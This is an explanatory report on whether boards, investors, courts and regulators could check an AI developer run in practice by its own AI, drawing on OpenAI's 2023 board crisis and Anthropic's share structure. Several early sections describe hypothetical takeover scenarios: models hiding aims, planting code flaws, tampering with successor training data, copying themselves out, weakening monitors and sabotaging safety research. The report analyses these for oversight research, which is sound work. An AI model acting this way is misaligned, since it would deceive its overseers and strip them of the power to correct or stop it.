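# Owners, investors, boards, courts and regulators as outside checks on an AI developer run by its own AI

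## How AI could come to run its own developer, and who outside might stop it

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like other large companies, they answer to shareholders, lenders, directors, judges and regulators who take no part in their daily operations. Each of these is an *outside check*, a person or body with some power to question, restrain or stop the company.

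These outside checks developed around companies in which people did the work. AI systems now do a large and growing share of the work at frontier developers, which publish figures on their reliance on their own models. Researchers on AI risk worry about what would happen if those systems were *misaligned*, meaning that they pursued aims their developers and users did not intend and would reject. In the extreme case, a company would become an *AI-run developer*, in which AI systems in practice direct research, security, reporting and operations while people keep the legal titles. Nobody has found such a company directed by misaligned AI, and the scenario is hypothetical.

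### How the work changes hands

The process starts with *internal use* (often called internal deployment), which is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including unreleased ones. Staff often have a model long before the public does. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues note in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research.

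Engineers first use the new model to write code, because it is quick and mostly right. Before long it also runs the experiments and suggests the next ones. By this stage thousands of copies are working as *agents*, models that carry out long tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. No person could read everything they produce, so other models monitor them. A research lead who finds two hundred finished experiments on Monday morning reads a digest that a model wrote. Models also write the first drafts of the safety team's report and the slides for the board. Nobody decides to put AI in charge, but managers end up approving work whose direction they did not set and could not easily reconstruct.

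Stix and colleagues describe the same progression in terms of permissions. A model may be allowed to read the company's code and data, write new code, and execute it, which includes merging its own changes without anyone's approval. Good practice in 2025 was for a human engineer to review AI-written code, but Stix and colleagues expected there to be more of it than engineers could review. At the far end of their scale, "virtual workers" replace whole teams and then most of the organisation.

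Anthropic has published detailed figures on how much work it has handed to agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents directed by employees were working six hours for every hour the employees worked themselves. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Four-fifths of the delays in Claude sessions at the company come from agents waiting for a person (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, 2026). These delays show that people are still involved in the work and can hold it up, but they are also a reason to let the agents proceed alone.

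Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, by the company's own index. Leading a task means doing most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the share had been under 1% in February, and that in August Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. According to the same report, Claude investigated how each task gets done and a separate Claude model assigned the grades, so Claude models produced a leading public measure of Anthropic's dependence on Claude. The report also says that automated monitors reviewing agents' finished work flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and that roughly 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer.

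OpenAI's figures suggest the same, though they measure how much AI output staff generate, not who sets the direction. In June 2026 its median researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output as in November 2025, and its median legal employee 13 times as much, according to Johnston, Holtz and colleagues in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. At that volume, it is unlikely that anyone reads all of the output.

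### Legal control and operational control

Legal control of a company lies with the people who hold its shares, sit on its board and sign its contracts. Operational control lies with whoever does the work and supplies the information the first group acts on. In most companies the two overlap heavily, but sometimes different people hold them. A government minister, for example, has formal authority over a department but may depend on its briefings to make decisions.

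In an AI-run developer, legal authority and actual control would be almost completely separate. The chief executive would still sign the order to start training the next model, but AI agents would have designed the training run, tested the previous model, interpreted the tests and written the one-page recommendation above the signature line. Every document in the company register would be accurate, and a lawyer checking who controlled the firm would find nothing wrong.

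*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations hand control to AI piecemeal, each time they delegate another task, rather than AI seizing it. The paper also distinguishes technical control, which means that someone can in fact monitor or stop the system, from institutional control, which means that an identifiable person has the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. This list is useful because a person can have some of these things without the others. For example, the chief executive of an AI-run developer would keep all of the authority but lose most of the information and time.

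A developer run by its own AI might be harmless and unusually productive if the AI pursued the goals its makers intended. But outsiders would have difficulty telling it from a dangerous one, because both could submit identical filings.

### Where the idea comes from

The scenario in which an AI takes over its developer through internal use owes a good deal to Richard Ngo's *Twitter thread on AI takeover scenarios* (2024). Ngo supposes that a laboratory trains a model better than the best humans at almost all computer-based tasks. In training, the model learns a helpful persona and perhaps a hidden one. The precedent is "Sydney", a persona that users drew out of Microsoft's Bing Chat and that talked about valuing freedom and made threats. A more capable version of Sydney would behave well during testing and wait. The laboratory's researchers then start using the model to write tens of thousands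 of lines of code a day, in which people would struggle to find a subtle security hole. Once the model had administrator access, it could tamper with its successor's training data, copy itself to outside servers, or alter the versions that customers use. Ngo does not expect AI reviewers to catch this reliably, because an input that makes one model misbehave can do the same to unrelated models.

In January 2025, most company safety policies concentrated on testing a model before its public release. That month METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their makers, objected in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that such tests do nothing about a model that misbehaves in training or during internal use. METR asked for earlier testing, disclosure of company policies and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

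In the main scenario described by Stix and colleagues, an AI system is given the mission to "improve AI R&D". It cuts training costs to a third, so the developers trust it with bigger jobs and more computing power. It then runs into ethics reviews, legal questions and people who dispute its objectives. Each time it succeeds by quietly working around one of these obstacles, training rewards the workaround. Eventually it routinely hides its aims (usually called *scheming*), weakens the monitoring, sabotages safety research that might expose it, and may covertly take control of the company. Stix and colleagues also describe a variant without a rogue AI, in which a few executives use the system to gather power for themselves.

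Speed matters in both stories, and a rough calculation shows how much it could increase. If better algorithms currently make training three times as efficient each year, efficiency after $t$ years is $E_0 \times 3^t$. If AI researchers tripled that yearly rate of improvement, it would be $E_0 \times 9^t$. Since $9^t = 3$ when $t = 1/2$, the company would make a year of ordinary progress in six months. The tripling is an assumption, not a forecast. Outsiders would find such a speed-up hard to notice because it would come from software alone, with no new data centre for them to see.

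In a short forum post, *A model of the final phase*, Mitchell Porter suggests that AIs will increasingly manage the companies that own them. Porter invites readers to imagine each company's model in place of its chief executive, such as Grok instead of Elon Musk or ChatGPT instead of Sam Altman, and thinks this "may already be half-true", since the executives surely ask their models for advice. One commenter listed what the models of the day still lacked for the job, chiefly long-term memory and stability, and perhaps persuasiveness and experience. Another asked whether the companies might collapse because people stopped wanting AI.

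In Ngo's scenario, the AI must at some point take access that nobody gave it, and investigators could discover that breach. In Porter's, people give the AI all of its authority voluntarily, so there may be no such breach. An investigator would have to look for the moment when the AI went from advising people to directing them, and that moment probably doesn't exist.

### Who stands outside

Shareholders own the company. They vote on directors and on large changes such as mergers, can usually ask to inspect certain records, and can sue or sell their shares, but they ordinarily cannot tell a manager what to do. Lenders and other funders have power through their contracts, which may entitle them to regular financial accounts, and because they can refuse to provide more money when the company needs it.

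Of these outside checks, directors are the closest to the company's work. They can call for documents, question executives and dismiss the chief executive, but most of them have other jobs and rely on what management shows them. Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. It also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects a majority of the board.

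A court can act only after somebody brings a case. It can then order a company to hand over documents, pay money or stop doing something, and can punish those who disobey. Regulators can open an inquiry themselves and, depending on the statute, demand reports, search premises, impose fines or ban conduct. It is less settled how far existing law covers a developer's internal use of its own AI, but Stix and colleagues found that many legal texts could be read to cover it.

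Outside evaluators such as METR examine models and practices, generally by agreement with the developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that these evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. They also argue that investors could price in the risk but more often reward speed, and that a government's rules apply only within its borders.

### The four steps

For any of these checks to halt an AI-run developer, someone outside must learn of the problem, judge it serious, decide to act, and have the decision carried out. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly define control as the capacity to detect a problem, challenge the decision and intervene "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Carrying out the decision is a separate step because a regulator's order to shut down a model doesn't stop the model until somebody revokes the passwords and turns off the servers, and in an AI-run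 developer the agents do that sort of work.

Getting four steps in a row to succeed is hard. If each had an 80% chance of success, and the chances were independent, the whole chain would succeed about 41% of the time ($0.8^4 \approx 0.41$). These numbers are only illustrative, and assuming independence is optimistic. The same AI systems might draft the incident report, brief the executive who answers the regulator's questions, and run the servers, so one failure could spoil every step.

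All four steps must also be finished before the damage becomes irreversible. A board that meets once a quarter can go three months before it learns anything, and by the calculation above, that equals six months of ordinary progress.

### Would the checks hold?

People who expect outside checks to hold point out that a developer depends on others. It needs customers, contracts, bank accounts, electricity and legal permission to operate, and its computers sit in buildings that police can enter. It also needs a great deal of money. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. A company with bills like that cannot ignore its funders for long. A forum post, *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, complains that stories in which vast numbers of AIs working as researchers turn on their employer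 tend to leave out geopolitics and the general messiness of the world, in which plans go wrong. Outsiders can use AI too. In principle, a regulator or an auditor could use capable models to examine a company's records.

Those who expect the checks to fail argue first that outsiders would know too little. When a company sells a model, users complain about it, and academics and rivals examine it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use produces none of these signals, and that regulators cannot independently find out what systems exist or what they do. Anthropic largely agrees. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that the world can't see inside AI laboratories, and its *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how far AI is speeding up AI development.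 Pessimists add that events may move too fast for institutions that work through meetings and hearings, and that outsiders would have no motive to look if results were good.

A more basic doubt is whether checks that work on people would work on an AI workforce. Even on people they have never worked all that well, as coups and civil wars show. When they do work, it is partly because a large plot needs many people, any of whom might talk. An AI workforce could consist of thousands of copies of a few models with much the same training, so a conspiracy of thousands would involve only a few independent minds. The same models would write the code, guard the network and help train their successors, which would give a misaligned model a way to pass on its aims. Anthropic itself has warned of misalignment that compounds across generations, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose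 control of them", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

Checks also depend on someone being able to tell an honest account from a dishonest one. If one AI system accused another of sabotage, the second denied it, and the work was beyond human understanding, a judge or director would have no way to settle the matter. Developers could train a model to report plots or to deny them, so neither answer would be evidence. Monitoring by AI has the same problem, because a monitor rewarded for flagging what people can recognise as an attack isn't rewarded for flagging one they can't. This second argument doesn't require a conspiracy, but it does require systems well ahead of the people checking them across most of the work, so it applies later than the argument about copies.

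These two camps contradict each other less than they seem to. The optimists' best points, about money, premises and police, concern the last two steps, and suggest that outsiders who had decided to stop a developer could probably do it, at least early on. The pessimists are most convincing about learning and judging, because outsiders are unlikely to use a power to close the company if they have seen no reason to. Much therefore depends on whether evidence can reach an outsider by some route that the company's AI systems don't control, such as an employee who talks, a stranger whose computers the models have broken into, or an evaluator with direct access to the records. Some of these routes remain open. Anthropic tripled in size over a year, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the employment study, so it has more potential human witnesses than before, even if each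 of them sees a smaller part of the work. It also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

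## OpenAI's board: the 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman and the controls added since

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was back in the job, and most of the directors who dismissed him had left the board.

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Its directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity. In principle, this left them freer than most boards to act against investors' interests. The fullest account of what happened comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early funder, accused Altman of letting the business overshadow the charity. The jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*,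 2026), but the case put many private messages and hours of sworn testimony on the record.

### What the directors knew

The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, did not, and they often knew little about what went on there. Toner learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to The Verge's live blog of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). She was not surprised, having grown "used to the board not being very informed about things".

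The case against Altman came from inside the company. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. After several conversations, the independent directors asked him for screenshots, and he wrote them a 52-page memo, in which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In his October 2025 testimony (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he recalled that most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions with the directors, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

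Sutskever checked very little of what he put in the memo. One allegation concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model then close to release. Altman had told Murati that, according to the legal department, OpenAI's internal safety board didn't need to review it. Murati found that this differed from what the department's head, Jason Kwon, was saying, and later testified that Altman's statement was untrue (*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*). Sutskever included the allegation without speaking to Kwon. When lawyers asked him two years later whether the review had taken place, he didn't know. He said the affair had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". The independent directors spoke to Murati themselves, but they still relied heavily on one executive's word and documents.

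### From Thursday to Wednesday

On Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced it the next day. Their stated reason was that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but they gave no examples. Some came out later at the trial. Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* lists alleged lies or omissions about OpenAI's safety processes, Altman's stake in its startup fund, and the release of products such as ChatGPT.

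Executives and industry figures publicly supported Altman, as did hundreds of employees in posts of their own. The executive team told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission, but Toner replied that it would be consistent. On Sunday the board issued a second statement, which Murati refused to sign. In it, the board called the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and complained that Altman's lack of transparency had stopped it from supervising the company.

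That night Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages, which show that she had already rehired him and that D'Angelo knew. Murati, the interim chief executive, was trying to reverse Altman's dismissal. The board replaced her with an outsider, Emmett Shear.

On Monday Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were "close to having the board resign". By then Sutskever, who had written the case for dismissal, had signed the employees' petition to reverse it. More than 750 people eventually signed a letter threatening to leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. Murati signed first. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire every OpenAI employee, so resigning was much less of a sacrifice. Altman returned five days after the dismissal (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

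Microsoft couldn't have outvoted the directors. It had provided more than 90% of OpenAI's early investment, but its own witness testified that it had no majority on the board and only a right to approve some transactions, according to the same live blog by Lopatto and Field. The other investors in the subsidiary had similar rights. Shivon Zilis, a former director, recalled Nadella describing Microsoft's position as "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying.

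### Why the dismissal did not last

The board completed three of the four steps. It learned of a problem, judged it serious and decided to act. It had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the dismissal last without a chief executive who would defend it and a staff that would stay, and Microsoft had offered the staff jobs.

One reading is that the dismissal was a legitimate check that failed because of money and loyalty. Employees held shares, in some cases worth millions of dollars, and Microsoft had a very large investment to protect. If those pressures were enough to reverse the dismissal, better conduct by the directors would have made little difference.

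The rival explanation is that the directors were at fault. Murati testified that they had not followed a process people could trust. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. According to Quartz (2026), Altman said the directors had offered little justification beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming with them. In their letter, the employees also objected to "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman", so some of them might have accepted a dismissal that was handled better.

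Murati's conduct is hard to reconcile with this second reading. She had supplied many of the reasons for the dismissal and knew them better than the directors did, but she still worked for Altman's return. Toner testified that Murati wanted to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". A fuller public explanation would have needed her evidence, and by Toner's account she had no interest in telling her team that she had influenced the decision. The directors explained themselves badly partly because their main witness would not speak up. A board that relies on confidential sources will often have this problem.

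### The conditions of October 2025

OpenAI later moved to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, at first on terms that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of it. State attorneys general supervise charities, so the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. After a year-long review, both attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions that appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and, in similar form, in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

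The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion (CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). It controls the company through a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint directors, as well as the power to remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

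The foundation also keeps the Safety and Security Committee. Altman once sat on it, as OpenAI disclosed when Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, joined. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board with authority to delay launches (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*). The memorandum lets the committee demand safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter, its chair, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and must be given the same safety information as its directors.

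California's attorney general must receive 21 days' written notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of its special stock or a move out of the state. Delaware's attorney general must receive advance notice of significant governance changes. Both should therefore hear beforehand if someone tries to strip the committee of its powers. But the notice provisions don't require anyone to tell them about a dangerous model or a committee that has stopped asking questions. California's officials could ask about either at their regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders.

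### Christiano and the count of independent directors

A foundation that shares its directors with the company will struggle to oversee it. The conditions therefore required the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on AI safety. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had a seat on both boards, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee.

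In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), Christiano estimated the risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

Critics accept that the appointment met the requirement but say the requirement was too weak. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, only two of the foundation's eleven directors do not also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who monitor the restructuring, counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among the ten who served before Christiano joined. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined in July lead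 banks that are OpenAI customers.

OpenAI can answer that Altman is the only director it employs, and that the memorandum lets the company's board decide which outside interests compromise a director's independence. The foundation says that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and that Christiano's appointment builds on what the attorneys general negotiated. Both sides can be right about the agreement's wording, but the critics' count is more relevant for a check that may have to act against the company's commercial interest.

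### What the committee can stop, and what it has stopped

The committee has explicit power over releases, but its power over training and internal use, where an AI takeover of a developer would most likely begin, is much less clear. Under the memorandum, it oversees safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment", and the foundation describes its remit as covering all of OpenAI. The committee is also promised "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Read broadly, this would let it block a training run or withdraw an unreleased model from staff. But the details are in a contract between the foundation and the company, which OpenAI has not published, and OpenAI has not explained what counts as a safety and security action. The committee may therefore examine internal work, but outsiders cannot confirm that it has the power to stop that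 work.

The committee has used its clear authority to delay model releases. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that the company had not pushed back. OpenAI has not revealed which models were delayed or for how long. There is no public evidence that the committee has ever permanently blocked a release or stopped internal work.

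Management seems to have ordered the most prominent halt so far, in August 2026. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra except where it already met stricter security controls.

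The company had also paused a type of training on its latest models for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It added in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated the model Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

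All three posts use "we", and none mentions the Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, required the pause. Under that policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. Managers therefore most likely applied their own rule, although OpenAI has not named the person or body that decided. The White House heard about the decision because OpenAI chose to tell it. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model became Critical but had not done so, and therefore had to devise the safeguards as it went along.

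The episode is good evidence that a frontier developer can interrupt expensive training when its managers want to, but it gives little evidence about whether outsiders could force it to. That February, Anthropic had dropped a comparable commitment to pause.

### The same board above an AI workforce

If a board with these powers oversaw an AI-run developer, Kolter's right to the company's safety information would be much less useful if the models under suspicion wrote the reports. In 2023 the directors got their information because two executives were unhappy and one of them kept screenshots. Equivalent exchanges among AI agents might take place where no employee would see them. OpenAI expects models soon to "drive most security work, including defending against other models". In its new monitoring system, automated investigators examine suspicious activity and page staff about likely breaches.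 Staff decide only on the alarms that reach them, and should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The evidence would also be harder to judge. Sutskever could have checked his evidence by telephoning Kwon, but directors who doubted a technical report from an AI system would need their own investigators. The memorandum lets the foundation use the company's staff and models free of charge, and the foundation's view prevails if the two disagree about what it reasonably needs. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to oversee the company. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Kolter, while the committee consists of part-time directors. A small permanent staff with its own access to the company's records would be a cheap improvement.

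The 2025 conditions help directors most in making the decision. Because directors may consider only the mission, they have a legal answer to executives who warn that the company will collapse. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, though in 2023 his answer was "definitely 'No'". A developer directed by misaligned AI would surely be such a case, but the directors would have to recognise it in time.

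The biggest difference from 2023 would be in carrying out the board's decision. The employees won because OpenAI could not run without them. If AI did their work, a board could dismiss a chief executive with less fear of a walkout, but employees who sided with the board, or who refused a dangerous order from management, would also have less leverage. Dismissing the chief executive would achieve little, because the AI systems would carry on as before. The board would have to suspend the systems, which would stop most of the company's research, security and reporting. The executives' warning in 2023 was partly a threat that people could withdraw, whereas this disruption would follow directly from switching the systems off.

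The board would also need a few people who still knew how to cut off the systems' access and would do it when told. Murati's example shows how much trouble one unwilling person in a key position can cause. Microsoft, which helped defeat the board in 2023, might be more useful this time, since a company that owns the data centres can turn off the machines without the developer's cooperation. But it would be shutting down its own investment, and the directors would need better evidence to persuade it than they could show anyone in 2023.

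## Anthropic's stock-market listing: what shareholders and funders can still demand

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold about 1.10 billion new shares to the public at $83 each, raising roughly $91.6 billion before fees. Seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately, according to Anthropic's closing announcement (2026). At OpenAI in 2023, Microsoft helped to defeat the directors without a board majority, because it could offer the staff jobs. Anthropic's new owners have few votes, so their influence would have to come mainly from money, and the company needs less of their money after the listing.

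### Who can vote on what

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises the stock market. The main part of the statement is the prospectus, which explains the business, its risks and its owners' rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock.

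| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
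| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote covers whatever the company puts to its shareholders as a body, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. The founders win it whenever they agree among themselves. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Selling more shares to the public would not change this, because new Class A stock doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1% (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

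The public offering was also fairly small, at 1.127 billion shares, including some sold by existing holders. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies that the offering was between 6% and 7% of the company. Its buyers would hold a small minority of the votes even if every share carried one vote.

Class A holders would gain influence in two situations. If most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The special share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* says the board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so one annual election could replace only about a third of it.

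There is a reasonable case for limiting shareholders' power in this way. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) cites the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who argued that Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that the directors' duties to shareholders obliged them to sell, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Anthropic's directors have more freedom to refuse such an offer, which helps a cautious board resist impatient investors. But the same arrangement would also let a reckless board ignore investors' worries.

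### Replacing the directors or the chief executive

The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The founders control three seats and the trust controls four, so removing Amodei against the founders' wishes would require the trust's directors to outvote the other three. If they refused, the trustees could remove them and elect replacements, although Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that one of the four seats carries an additional approval requirement.

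With all four of its seats filled, the trust had a majority of one on Anthropic's board. One of those seats was vacant in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post on the rules before the listing. That left three directors chosen by the trust alongside Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; and a director elected by investors. Under the pre-listing rules the chief executive broke ties, so on paper Dario Amodei would have decided a three-to-three vote on his own dismissal.

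The trustees' qualifications matter too, since they would have to judge whether the evidence was serious. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a group of experts in AI and ethics. At the time of the October filing, the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth place was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. These trustees could probably recognise a dishonest executive, but they would need technical help from people who did not depend on Anthropic's own systems to recognise a dishonest model.

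Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote. They must give advance notice to the board's nominating committee, on which Daniela Amodei sits. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do that committee's work, but it exempts a "controlled company", and the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic one. The right to notice is weaker than a veto, but it means that Amodei, a senior executive, hears early about changes in the body meant to oversee the executives.

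Trustees cannot halt a training run themselves, because the prospectus denies them authority over daily management and strategy. It is less clear which decisions must go to the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, as saying he had seen no explicit requirement to consult the board on questions such as the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and the trust elected both of its members. OpenAI's equivalent committee has written authority to halt a release.

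### How founders and employees could overrule the trust

Before the listing, Anthropic's charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. They could convert its special share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes of stock. In a forum post, a user called loops inferred that any way to dissolve the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

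The listing introduced Class E shares. When the plan became known in September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz concluded from the full prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Presumably the founders would vote Class F shares and the employees Class E, and neither group could overrule the trust alone.

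In a serious dispute between the founders and the trust, the employees would therefore hold the deciding votes. They might vote well, since they work closest to the models and some would notice trouble before any trustee did. But OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's employees, like them, own shares whose value depends on the company's growth. If AI ran the company, employees would also know less about its work, because AI agents would write most of what they read about it. As agents replaced staff, fewer people would be entitled to vote Class E. A founder who trusted the models completely could then sincerely campaign to overrule the trust, even if no other body had begun to doubt the models.

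### The argument from funding dependence

Investors who cannot outvote the founders can still refuse to give the company money. Many people who expect outside checks to hold rely on this argument, and it is a good one. A frontier developer contracts for computing power years before it has earned enough to pay for it, so it must keep going back to investors. Each time, they can ask whatever they like and decline to invest if the answers are poor. They can also decline because of a vague unease, without understanding the technology or proving anything to a judge.

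An investor's refusal to buy shares also takes effect without anyone inside the company acting on it, whereas an order to shut down a model needs someone there to carry it out. Misaligned AI that had taken over a developer would still need chips and electricity, so it would have to keep the company's funders content or find another way to pay.

Anthropic's obligations seem to support this, because they are larger than any company could pay out of its savings. By early November its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That was up from the roughly $800 billion that Mowshowitz had found in the October filing.

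However, the payments are spread over about two decades, and investors can refuse money only when Anthropic asks for it. The argument's strength therefore depends on how soon Anthropic will need investors again.

### How long the money would last

By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing. Zinner, working from the final prospectus, puts the proceeds of the public and private sales at about $117 billion after fees. Together that makes $248 billion. Call this sum $C$, and let $S$ be the company's yearly spending and $R$ its yearly revenue. If spending exceeds revenue and nobody invests or lends any more, the money lasts for

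$$t = \frac{C}{S - R}$$

years. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $0.6 billion, so its costs were about $17.5 billion. Over a full year, that rate would give revenue of $68 billion and costs of $70 billion.

| Assumption | Yearly spending | Yearly revenue | Money lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third quarter repeats indefinitely | $70 billion | $68 billion | More than a century |
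| Every customer leaves and costs stay the same | $70 billion | $0 | 3.5 years |
| Spending doubles and revenue stays flat | $140 billion | $68 billion | 3.4 years |
| Spending triples and revenue stays flat | $210 billion | $68 billion | 1.7 years |

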